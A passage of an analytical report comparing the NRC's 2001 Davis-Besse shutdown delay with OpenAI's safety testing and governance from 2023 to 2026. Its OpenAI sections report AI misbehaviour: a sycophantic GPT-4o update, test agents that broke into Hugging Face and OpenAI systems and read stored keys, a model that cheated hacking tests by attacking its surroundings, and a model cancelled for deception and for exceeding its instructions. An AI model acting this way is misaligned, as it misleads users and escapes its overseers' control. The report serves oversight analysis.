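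A rough figure for the saving comes from *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a review of the case by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. During a 42-day shutdown in 2000, FirstEnergy spent about $23 million on electricity to replace what Davis-Besse would have generated. At that rate, keeping the reactor idle from 31 December to 16 February would have cost about $26 million. A quick inspection would have cost less, if FirstEnergy could have found the equipment.

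The company had economised on the lid before. A structure above the lid left only 18 openings, each 5 by 7 inches, through which workers could look at the nozzles and clean around them. For more than a decade FirstEnergy put off a modification that would have given them better access, mainly because of its cost. Workers also ran out of time to remove all the dried boric acid on the lid before the plant was due to restart. (Operators dissolve boric acid in the cooling water to help control the nuclear reaction.)

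Each inspection therefore covered less than the one before. According to *Anatomy of a Flawed Decision* (Gunter and Lochbaum, 2002), a critical report from two campaign groups, workers examined 94% of the nozzles in 1996, 72% in 1998 and 65% in 2000. They never examined four nozzles at the top of the lid. By putting off the modification, FirstEnergy had saved money but lost the evidence that could have settled the argument in 2001.

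### The draft order and the deal

In November 2001 the head of NRC's reactor office sent his superiors a draft order to close Davis-Besse by 31 December. He wrote in a covering note that without the inspections, "adequate protection of the public health and safety cannot be assured". NRC's lawyers had no objection to the order.

NRC's Inspector General, its internal watchdog, reconstructed what happened next in *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head* (2002). On 27 November a senior NRC manager phoned the president of FirstEnergy's nuclear company, told him that the order had gone to the Commissioners, and asked whether he could offer anything that would persuade NRC not to issue it. FirstEnergy sent a list the same afternoon.

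FirstEnergy offered to start refuelling on 16 February, the earliest it could get new fuel. Until then it would run the reactor 7°F cooler to slow the cracking, postpone maintenance on the emergency pumps so they would be ready, and assign an operator to switch the pumps to a new water supply after an accident. The company claimed that running the reactor cooler would reduce the risk of core damage from a cracked nozzle by 16%, and that the other two measures would each reduce it by 17%.

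These claims were doubtful. An NRC engineer calculated that running the reactor cooler for two months would shorten a crack by less than 2 of the 360 degrees around a nozzle. One NRC official told GAO that the measures were "window dressing". NRC staff had expected the operator to make a significant difference, but after accepting the deal they learned that FirstEnergy planned to add the job to someone's existing duties. Even if all three percentages were right and the effects multiplied together, the measures would have cut the risk by only about 42%.

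The earlier date made more difference. One NRC manager calculated that if a crack grew by one unit by 31 December, the latest date NRC had been prepared to accept, it would grow by four units by FirstEnergy's original date and by 2.1 units by the date in the deal. He called this "a pretty good compromise".

On 28 November, a group of 12 to 16 NRC staff met to discuss the offer and voted twice. They first voted on whether to accept it, and three people preferred to issue the order. They then voted on whether a nozzle was likely to shoot out, or another serious event was likely to happen, before 16 February. Everyone agreed that this was unlikely and that no significant safety concern ruled out running the reactor until then. The three dissenters told the head of the office that they did not feel strongly enough to file a formal objection, and NRC dropped the order.

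The second question was easier to agree on than the first. The NRC later estimated the chance of losing a nozzle during those weeks at about 1 in 500. Almost anyone would call that unlikely, but a regulator may still refuse to accept the risk.

### The risk estimate

The NRC estimated the risk of running the reactor past December by multiplying the frequency of nozzle failures by the chance that such a failure would damage the core. It calculated the frequency partly from information from FirstEnergy, and took the chance of core damage entirely from the company.

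| Quantity | Estimate | As odds |
|---|---|---|
| Nozzle failures per year | 2×10⁻² | 1 in 50 |
| Chance that a failure damages the core | 2.7×10⁻³ | 1 in 370 |
| Added core damage per year (the product) | 5.4×10⁻⁵ | 1 in 18,500 |
| The same risk over seven weeks | 7×10⁻⁶ | 1 in 140,000 |
| NRC's figure for seven weeks | 5×10⁻⁶ | 1 in 200,000 |

Seven weeks is about 13% of a year, which gives the 7×10⁻⁶. NRC used 10% and got 5.4×10⁻⁶. It told GAO that it then lowered the figure to 5×10⁻⁶ to account for uncertainties, which is a strange reason to lower a risk estimate. Neither step changed the result much, but both made the risk look smaller.

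Even the lower figure was higher than NRC usually accepted. Under the guidance its staff were using, NRC would generally refuse a change that added 1×10⁻⁵ or more to the yearly frequency of core damage. The estimated increase for Davis-Besse was more than five times that limit. It would roughly double the plant's normal risk, which FirstEnergy had put at between 4×10⁻⁵ and 6.6×10⁻⁵ a year. GAO also cited a limit of 5×10⁻⁷ for temporary changes, which NRC's seven-week figure exceeded tenfold. NRC replied that this limit was meant for equipment briefly out of service. GAO conceded that the limit was not directly relevant, but an official involved in the decision had brought it up.

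NRC's main defence was that the risk would last only seven weeks and that it had allowed much higher risks at other plants. In February 2004, after GAO had challenged the estimate, NRC also averaged the seven weeks of risk over a whole year, assuming no added risk for the rest of that year. This gave a figure of 5×10⁻⁶, which was below the limit. GAO's consultants, three professors of engineering, compared this to a driver who goes at 100 miles an hour for a tenth of the time, leaves the car in the garage for the rest, and claims an average speed of 10. GAO found no sign that anyone had calculated the yearly average before 2004.

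NRC had a point, since a short exposure to a risk does less expected harm than a long one. In fact, a plain comparison of costs favours the delay if the estimate was right. Suppose, pessimistically, that core damage would do $100 billion of harm. At 1 in 140,000, the added expected loss is about $700,000, far less than the $26 million that a seven-week shutdown might have cost. On these assumptions the delay was a mistake only if it raised the chance of core damage by more than about 1 in 3,800. Using FirstEnergy's figure of 1 in 370 for the emergency systems, that would take about a 1-in-10 chance of a burst within the seven weeks. (A burst that the emergency systems contained would also be very expensive, so the true limit is lower.)

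So the delay would still have been worthwhile even if the NRC's estimate had been wrong by a factor of ten. For the delay not to be worthwhile, the estimate would have had to miss something much more likely than a cracked nozzle to burst the lid.

### What the estimate left out

The estimate covered only cracks running around a nozzle. It left out lengthwise cracks because they were much less likely to break the nozzle. But lengthwise cracks let out water containing boric acid, which corrodes the kind of steel in the lid. GAO's consultants concluded that the estimate was too low mainly because it left out corrosion.

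NRC's staff seem to have assumed that any leaking water would flash into steam and leave dry, harmless crystals of boric acid. This often happens, but some of the water can stay liquid under the crystals, and as it evaporates the acid becomes more concentrated and more corrosive. In 1987 the manufacturer Westinghouse reported that boric acid could eat through steel at more than 4 inches a year. French plants had found corrosion from leaks during the 1990s. In a 1994 internal memo, NRC accepted that a cracked nozzle could lead to corrosion of the lid, but it cited analyses suggesting that the damage would take at least six to nine years to become serious, and set the problem aside as not urgent.

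By 2001 there were also warning signs at Davis-Besse itself. Between late 1998 and May 2001, workers cleaned boric acid off the air coolers 28 times, a job rarely needed before. Filters on the radiation monitors clogged hundreds of times, and some contained rust. A FirstEnergy employee said that in 2000 he had shown photographs of rusty deposits on the lid to one of the NRC's inspectors at the plant. The inspector did not remember the photographs but said he would not have thought them important.

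The NRC allowed up to 1 gallon a minute of leakage from unidentified sources, and Davis-Besse stayed well below that. FirstEnergy later estimated that the nozzle beside the hole had leaked 0.025 gallons a minute, a fortieth of the limit. A plant could therefore satisfy the rule on unidentified leaks while its reactor's lid was corroding.

The staff also knew their estimate was very uncertain. Gunter and Lochbaum reproduce an NRC briefing slide that put the added risk, without FirstEnergy's measures, between 1.1×10⁻⁶ and 1.3×10⁻⁴ a year. The top of that range is over 100 times the bottom and 13 times NRC's usual limit. GAO's consultants said NRC never did a proper analysis of the uncertainty, and that if it had, the estimate would have been of questionable value.

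NRC did challenge some of FirstEnergy's claims. FirstEnergy wanted credit for its inspections of 1996, 1998 and 2000, but NRC counted only the first because the evidence from the other two was so poor, and this raised its estimate of the risk. The staff were sceptical of the company's assurances about the danger they were looking for, but they had largely stopped thinking about corrosion. One NRC engineer told the Inspector General that corrosion "was not on the radar screen".

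### Proof that only a shutdown could supply

Davis-Besse's licence did not allow any leak through the wall of the reactor vessel or its nozzles. If the operators found one, they had to shut the reactor down within 36 hours. NRC had good reason to think there was one, because the six other American reactors from the same manufacturer all had cracked, leaking nozzles. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for predicting the next case from a few earlier ones, puts the chance that the seventh had them too at 7 in 8. An NRC note of 8 November 2001, quoted by the anti-nuclear group NIRS, records a FirstEnergy vice president as acknowledging "a high likelihood" of leaks.

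NRC nevertheless decided that without direct proof of a leak, it could not order the plant to shut down for breaking its licence. Getting that proof meant inspecting the nozzles, which required shutting down the reactor. GAO called this a Catch-22. The Inspector General found that NRC seemed to have adopted an "unreasonably high burden" of absolute proof before it would close a plant.

The Commission's chairman, Meserve (2003), replied in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel* that the draft order rested on NRC's lack of reasonable assurance that the plant was safe, not on a breach of the licence, and that reasonable assurance does not require absolute proof. He was right about the draft. But the head of the reactor office told the Inspector General that he had never intended to issue the order, because he lacked a legal basis for it. The Commission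 answered that no senior official remembered him raising such doubts, and that NRC would certainly have issued the order if FirstEnergy had failed to justify a later date. If the head of the office did believe he needed more proof than the law required, the lower legal standard would hardly have affected his decision.

The deadline caused a similar difficulty. NRC's staff had chosen 31 December because it gave owners about five months to arrange an inspection. When the Commissioners' assistants asked why running the reactor on 5 January would be worse than on 31 December, the staff had no good answer. Any deadline is open to this objection, because a growing crack makes each day only slightly more dangerous than the day before. An owner can use the same argument to ask for repeated extensions.

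In August, NRC had told owners that they could either inspect on time or show that waiting was safe. By late November, its own staff were trying to show that waiting was dangerous, which was much harder to prove without looking inside the reactor. This change favoured the plant's owner, which had put off improving access to the lid.

Gunter and Lochbaum argue that NRC's fundamental mistake was setting a date instead of ordering an immediate shutdown. An immediate order would have been easier to defend on paper, but if the inspection equipment was not available, it would have left several plants idle for weeks.

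### What the inspection found

Davis-Besse shut down on 16 February 2002, and inspectors found 24 cracks in five nozzles. Nine ran lengthwise and went all the way through the nozzle wall. Only one ran around a nozzle, and it was just over an inch long and did not go all the way through. No nozzle had been close to shooting out, so the staff had been right about the danger they had estimated.

In March, during repairs, workers found the hole beside one of the nozzles. It was about 5 inches long and 4 to 5 inches wide, and it went through the full 6 inches of steel. Only the vessel's thin stainless steel lining still held back the water. The lining was less than a third of an inch thick and was not designed to hold pressure. It had bulged and begun to crack.

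In a preliminary analysis two years later, the NRC estimated that the lid would have lasted another 2 to 13 months. If it had lasted only 2 months, it would have burst in mid-April, about two weeks after the date FirstEnergy had first proposed. The deal added about six weeks to that margin.

An NRC inspection team concluded that the corrosion had gone unnoticed for at least four years. If so, the hole was already deep by 31 December, and the delay mostly meant seven more weeks when it could have burst. FirstEnergy's own investigation had also described slow corrosion. But in a later dispute with its insurer, the company relied on a new analysis by the consultancy Exponent, concluding that the hole could have formed in as little as a few weeks. NRC noted in 2007 that FirstEnergy had not reconciled the two timelines, or explained how the new one fitted with the rust and boric acid that workers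 had been finding for years. The slow account fits that evidence much better. If the fast one were correct, the delay would look far worse, because much of the hole could have formed during it.

### Did FirstEnergy's finances drive the delay?

The Inspector General concluded that the delay was due "in large part" to a wish to lessen the financial impact on FirstEnergy. There was evidence that NRC considered cost. It had made reducing unnecessary burdens on the industry an official goal, and a memorandum of 21 November shows that the head of its reactor office had discussed the cost of an early shutdown with FirstEnergy's president. Another senior official wrote in an e-mail that NRC could justify closing the plants at once, but that making them sit idle for a month waiting for equipment would "clearly be punitive".

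All five Commissioners rejected the finding. Meserve wrote for them that NRC considers costs only once it is satisfied about safety, and that the staff had agreed unanimously there was no significant safety concern. He called four of the report's five findings "unjustified, unfair, and misleading", but conceded that the staff should have written down their reasons sooner and made sure they understood FirstEnergy's measures. He also thought it unfair to judge a decision about cracks by the later discovery of corrosion.

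The Inspector General's office then seemed to retreat a little. George Mulley, one of its senior investigators, told ENR that the office stood by the report but had not said the staff gave too much weight to finances or sacrificed public safety. The two sides therefore disagree less than the angry language suggests. Both accept that NRC considered the cost to FirstEnergy, but they disagree about whether it did so before or after deciding that the delay was safe.

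GAO found nothing in the records to support or refute NRC's position, partly because nobody had kept notes of the important meetings. NRC promised FirstEnergy a written explanation in December 2001 and sent it a year later, but the explanation did not fully show how the delay met the five safety principles in NRC's guidance. NRC staff had told the Commissioners' assistants on 30 November 2001 that four of the five were not explicitly met.

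The order of events gives some support to the Inspector General. In mid-November the head of the office wrote that running past December was unacceptable, and by the end of the month he had accepted it. Other plants had meanwhile reported no immediately dangerous cracks, which was a real reason for more confidence. But NRC had learned little new about Davis-Besse's lid, and some of its staff thought the measures FirstEnergy offered would help very little. Cost probably influenced how much reassurance NRC required, even if every official sincerely believed the plant was safe.

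GAO did not necessarily question the decision itself, given what NRC knew at the time. That seems fair about the cracks, but it is more lenient about the corrosion, because NRC had the 1994 memo, the Westinghouse tests and its own inspectors' reports, and nobody considered them together.

NRC was also more independent than most of the assessors in the earlier cases. It did not pay for the inspection or answer to FirstEnergy, and it had the power to close the plant. Industry fees covered most of its budget, but those fees did not depend on leniency toward any one company. Its weakness was that it relied on FirstEnergy for information. In October 2001 FirstEnergy falsely told NRC that earlier inspections had covered the whole lid, and NRC's staff did not independently check the results.

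### The cost, and what NRC changed

Davis-Besse stayed closed for two years. The shutdown cost FirstEnergy about $640 million, including $47 million for a new lid and $348 million for replacement electricity. Shutting down on 31 December would have avoided little of this if the hole was already there. FirstEnergy made the expensive mistakes earlier, when it put off the modification and restarted the plant without cleaning the lid properly.

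*Degradation of the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station Reactor Pressure Vessel Head* (Howell, 2002) gives the conclusions and 51 recommendations of a task force that NRC set up to examine its own procedures. NRC has since required more thorough examinations of reactor lids. NRC also says that it trained its inspectors to detect corrosion and leaks, and changed its reviews to notice sooner when a plant's managers stop putting safety first.

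GAO wanted NRC to go further and write specific guidance on when to shut down a plant, including how good the evidence has to be. It pointed out that NRC had ordered an operating plant to shut down only once in 28 years, after finding control room staff asleep in 1987. NRC declined, saying that its existing rules covered the vast majority of situations and that its most senior managers could decide the unusual ones.

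## OpenAI: shorter safety testing and reorganised safety teams, 2023–2026

OpenAI needed nobody's permission to cut back its safety testing, whereas FirstEnergy had to persuade a regulator before it could postpone the inspection at Davis-Besse. In 2025, people who had worked on OpenAI's tests told a newspaper that the time allowed for them had shrunk from months to days. Others had already said that OpenAI never delivered the computing power it had promised for safety research. The company rejects some of these accounts. In 2026 it also took expensive precautions, pausing part of its training for two weeks and cancelling the release of a new model.

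### What testers look for, and what limits them

Before deciding whether to release a frontier AI model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, OpenAI runs a long series of tests. The contents list of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, gives an idea of the range. Testers checked whether the model refused harmful requests, whether users could trick it into complying, how often it made things up, and whether it deceived people or ignored restrictions. Britain's AI Security Institute and the research group Apollo Research did some of this work. The tests for catastrophic abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, start on page 71.

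Those last tests follow OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's published policy on which abilities are dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. The framework sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger precautions. Testers start with automated tests and can go on to slower work, such as laboratory studies or having experts try to get dangerous help from the model. They use a version that hardly ever refuses, since an attacker might find a way round the refusals. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, because people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release.

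Time matters in safety testing because testers have to search for faults. By the surgeons' rule of thumb, if testers don't see a fault in 300 conversations, they can conclude only that it occurs in fewer than about 1 in 100. In spring 2025 about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If each of them had one conversation a week, a fault that occurs in 1 in 100 conversations would affect 5 million people a week. Automated tests can cover far more conversations than human testers can, but they detect only faults that somebody has thought of and knows how to score. A company needs specialists to find the rest, and they are scarce. Every test also uses computing power that the company could otherwise use for training or sell to customers.

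### The promise of 20% of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. The promise did not cover computing power secured later, so if OpenAI's total grew tenfold, the promised amount would be only 2% of it.

The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI broke the team up. Leike wrote publicly that the team had at times struggled to get computing power. About half a dozen unnamed people told Fortune that it had never received anything close to the promised 20%, and that the company's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests. OpenAI published neither figures that would have settled the matter nor a revised assessment arguing that the problem was easier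 or less urgent than it had seemed in 2023. The promise still had three years to run, so a slow start did not strictly break it, but with the team gone, it was hard to tell what keeping it would mean.

OpenAI was losing safety researchers at the same time. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 remained of roughly 30 people who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), the very capable AI that OpenAI aims to build. His account is better evidence than an anonymous one because he gave his name, though he had been gone for months by then. He described people giving up one by one, which is different from a company cutting jobs, although OpenAI would save the same salaries if it didn't replace them.

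Several reorganisations are better documented. Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman* that the company had moved Aleksander Mądry, who set up its Preparedness team to test for catastrophic risks, to a different research role. Later in 2024 OpenAI disbanded a team that studied how ready the company and the world were for AGI, according to *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI*. It has since broken up the seven-person team that promoted its mission, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. When it disbanded these two teams, OpenAI moved the work or the staff to other teams. Reassigning seven people saves little money, and a team's name is poor evidence of how much safety work gets done.

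### From months to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply reduced the time for safety testing. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarises the report. Testers had six months for GPT-4, released in 2023, but only days for the newer and more capable o3. People involved said that the tests had become less thorough and lacked resources, and that OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. These sources were anonymous, so outsiders cannot tell how many testers shared their views.

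One complaint that was easier to check concerned OpenAI's commitment to test specially trained versions of its models, since an attacker might give a model extra training in, say, virology. This takes custom data and outside experts, and the newspaper reported that OpenAI had done it only with older, less capable models. The safety document for o3-mini is consistent with this, since the only such result it contains is for the older GPT-4o.

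Another complaint was that testers often worked on an unfinished version of a model, which a former technical employee called bad practice. OpenAI replied that these versions were nearly identical to the final ones. Unfinished versions also make testing periods hard to compare, because a tester can spend months with a model but only days with the version that the public gets. OpenAI writes in its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that more than 100 outside testers had access to GPT-4o for several months before its launch in 2024, but they were given a series of snapshots from different stages of training.

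Johannes Heidecke, then head of safety systems, did not deny that testing had become faster. He said that OpenAI had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and the company credited automation. This is a revised assessment of a sort, since it implies that the extra months had been preventing less harm than people thought, and it may be partly right. If the o3 testers had one week instead of six months, automation would have to make them about 26 times as productive to cover the same ground. That is easily possible for running set questions, but much less plausible for an expert trying to think of an attack that nobody has tried. OpenAI could have checked its claim by testing one model on both the long and the short schedule and comparing the results, but its published defence did not include such a comparison.

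### What the 2025 framework dropped

OpenAI revised its safety framework in the same month. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the new version as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. The new version dropped persuasion, the danger that a model could manipulate people on a large scale, which the original *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had covered.

OpenAI did publish its reasons this time. It now reserves the framework for severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A risk must also be plausible, measurable and new, and its harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI wrote that persuasion does not meet these criteria but did not say which ones it fails. It planned to address persuasion through rules against political manipulation and by investigating misuse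 after release. These reasons are not evidence that models had become less persuasive or people harder to fool. OpenAI had changed its definition of the risks it was looking for, somewhat as NASA officials proposed to do by no longer counting cracks as engine failures. Unlike them, OpenAI kept other precautions against the danger and announced the change publicly.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi accepted that much of the problem of AI persuasion needs a society-wide response, but thought OpenAI should still track it. Under the old framework, the worst level of persuasion was the ability to convince almost anyone to act against their own interests, and a model that could do this would seem capable of severe harm.

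A year later, OpenAI included persuasion again in a different document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European law. The framework lists harmful manipulation, including interference in elections, among the risks it covers. It also uses a much lower bar for serious harm, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. But OpenAI has set no levels of danger for manipulation and calls its approach exploratory. It still prefers to watch for manipulation after release instead of testing for it beforehand.

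OpenAI also made some smaller cuts in the 2025 revision. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of topics for further research, arguing that building a bomb takes classified knowledge and material that is very hard to get. This argument about likelihood is reasonable, and outsiders can judge it. The company also gave safety drills a lower priority than continuous attempts to break its own safeguards.

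Other changes made the framework stricter. OpenAI began to track AI that speeds up AI research as a separate danger, and it required written reports on each model's abilities and safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside assessment, praises the new attention to models that misbehave while staff use them internally. It also points out that OpenAI did not specify how confident it must be that a safeguard works, which makes the framework a weak commitment.

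### Who decides

The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI managers, reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, appoints its members for a year at a time and makes every final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk. The chief executive can also decide without the group, which under the framework does not have "the ability to 'filibuster'". Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits OpenAI with strong external testing but recommends removing its leaders' power to override the group.

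The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above the chief executive and can reverse a decision. It belongs to the nonprofit foundation that oversees the company. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's conversion to a more ordinary company, reports that the committee's chairman, Zico Kolter, testified about its work during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model, that its questions had delayed others, and that nobody had resisted. So the committee does use its powers, though OpenAI has not said which models it delayed or why.

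The committee comes closer to outside review than anything else in OpenAI's structure. When the company restructured in 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that its directors would consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits, in safety decisions. But the committee consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it has its own staff. Every member of the foundation's board except Kolter also sits on the company's board. The directors depend on OpenAI for information, much as the NRC depended on FirstEnergy.

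### The clause about rivals

The framework also contains a rule for weakening its own requirements. Suppose that another company releases a model with dangerous abilities and without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may lower the safeguards it requires for that kind of danger, as long as it meets these conditions:

- OpenAI judges that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
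- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other company's, and shares information to support that claim.

According to Not For Private Gain, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (version 2) was still the latest in September 2026, although OpenAI had committed to reviewing the framework at least once a year.

The argument for the clause is sound. If an attacker can get the same help from a rival's unguarded model, a refusal from OpenAI's model prevents little harm. In the inequality for judging a cut, *d*, the amount by which the cut raises the probability of an accident, is then smaller. OpenAI would be keeping an expensive precaution that now has little effect. Anthropic has reasoned about its rivals in a similar way.

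Working out *d* is difficult. A second unguarded model helps attackers who could not use the first, or who need a more capable one. The rival might also repair its safeguards a month later, after OpenAI has relaxed its own. The last condition protects less than it appears to. If the rival's safeguards stopped 10% of attacks, OpenAI could go from stopping 95% to stopping 11% and still be more protective than the rival. Only the first condition would then rule out that reduction, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition, with no numerical threshold for a meaningful increase.

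The clause would at least require OpenAI to announce the cut, which it did not do with the 20% promise or the shorter tests. Rivals can also influence its decisions less publicly. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group is supposed to consider the risk that other companies' models already create when it judges whether safeguards are good enough for an ordinary release.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

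Ten days after publishing the new framework, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company came to release the update.

After its initial training, a model like GPT-4o generates answers that other systems score, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added scores based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. People often approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI thinks this and other changes, which had each looked helpful separately, together weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

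The update then went through several checks:

| Check | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Maths, coding, quality of conversation, personality | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly help for malicious users, plus answers about subjects such as suicide and health | Did not block the launch |
| Trial with a small number of users | Thumbs up or down, preferences between answers, patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |
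| Conversations with expert testers | How the model behaves in practice | Some said it "felt" slightly off |

None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but nobody had made that work part of the release process. The expert testers did not identify the fault either, though some were worried about a change in tone and style.

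OpenAI therefore had to weigh good results against a few people's unease. It released the update because of the good reaction in the trial, a decision it has since called "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

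The trial was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up ratings and then used thumbs-up ratings to judge it. A model that had learned to flatter people would do well in both training and the trial. The testers' unease was vague, but it was the only evidence in the table from people whose job was to judge the model's behaviour and not just whether they enjoyed it.

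The testers' warnings may have seemed less convincing at the time than they do in hindsight. If some tester says that nearly every update feels slightly off, the warning means little, and OpenAI has not said how often testers say this. But the company had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality in about a year, so delaying one by a week or two to investigate would hardly have mattered. It also had no revised assessment explaining why the testers' doubts deserved less weight than the trial.

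This risk was easier to take than one at a nuclear plant because OpenAI could undo the release within days. Watching real users is often a sensible way to find small faults, but it works badly when the harm is quick or permanent, and some people who talked to the model that weekend may have been in a fragile state. OpenAI acknowledged that it had paid too little attention to how many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

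Neither version of the safety framework would probably have helped. It applies to models with new dangerous abilities, and an update that flatters people is far from being able to persuade almost anyone to do anything. OpenAI instead promised to change its ordinary checks. It would test for sycophancy before each release and block a launch over bad behaviour, even if the only evidence was a tester's judgement and the trial results looked good.

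### The disputed end of the Preparedness team

According to Not For Private Gain, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in a July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In November, the Los Angeles Times reported that California had sued OpenAI, alleging that poor safeguards had made the attack foreseeable.

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team, which Mądry had set up, at the end of July. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the newspaper said that separate senior staff had taken over subjects such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and that the company had described the change as streamlining before a public share sale. Nobody appeared to have lost a job.

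OpenAI denied the Financial Times report. A spokesperson said that the preparedness team still existed and that the leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologised for repeating the original story and said that the only change was the departure of Dylan Scandinaro as head of preparedness. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when Constantin updated the article on 18 August.

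The two accounts are fairly similar, and in both, different people are in charge of different dangers. The accounts differ on whether those people still form a team, which matters if nobody else looks at the dangers together. OpenAI's own framework gives a reason for considering them together. A model that is good at cyberattacks and can work for long periods without supervision might get past the company's monitoring, and OpenAI could then lose track of every other risk as well. In OpenAI's account, Jain has that overall view. The Safety Advisory Group should have it too, because the framework makes the group, not the Preparedness team, responsible for reviewing each model. Neither account includes a revised assessment, and OpenAI did not claim that catastrophic risks had become smaller.

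### The pause in training

OpenAI's documents confirm that it paused training in the summer of 2026, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, says that after the break-in the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives scores. During the pause, OpenAI's engineers strengthened the barriers around the computers where models train. OpenAI held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

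OpenAI says that the new security caused "great cost and delays" to its research, but it gives no dollar figure. The most precise figure it has published is for monitoring, in which other AI systems watch what a model does and alert staff to anything suspicious. This takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the model itself. (It is unrelated to OpenAI's 2023 promise of 20% of all the computing power it had at the time.) A spokesperson said that customers would not pay for the monitoring directly, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

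The figure also suggests what OpenAI had been saving by concentrating its monitors of the models' reasoning on the work it considered riskiest. The monitors were not running on the tests that led to the break-in, and OpenAI published its judgement of which work was riskiest only after that judgement had turned out to be wrong.

OpenAI also had more reason than usual to pay for precautions, because an unusually large share of the damage, *s* in the earlier inequality, fell on OpenAI itself. The agents had broken into its own research systems as well as Hugging Face's and had read hundreds of its stored passwords and keys.

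The pause overlapped with a decision about a new model called Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, the higher of its framework's two levels. A model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that the company released the model two days later.

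The company had new evidence that this was safe. In one set of tests, it gave models very hard hacking tasks and an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. The earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to cheat in 56% of the tests when its usual safeguards were off, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol. Other safeguards had to catch the remaining 8.5%. OpenAI restricted the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, and it did not invoke the clause about rivals.

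But OpenAI had not followed the order it set for itself in 2025. The framework calls for halting development at the Critical level until OpenAI has specified which safeguards would be sufficient, and the company had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI was improvising safeguards when it should already have had a standard. OpenAI could answer that it stopped the work that fell short of its new rules and described those rules publicly. It did keep the expensive part of the precaution. Even so, within four weeks it wrote the standard and judged that Astra had met it, while a finished model was waiting for release.

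OpenAI was stricter with its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In late September it cancelled the model's October release after it had done badly on tests of its behaviour. Jain said the model was more likely than earlier ones to deceive and to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, confirms that the company held the model back and adds that its new safety requirements slow releases.

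Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for scrapping the model but argues that a private company should not make that decision. The bad test results came from OpenAI, and under its framework the chief executive could have accepted the risk and released the model anyway, unless the board's committee stepped in.

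## Anthropic: rewriting the conditions for a pause, 2023–2026

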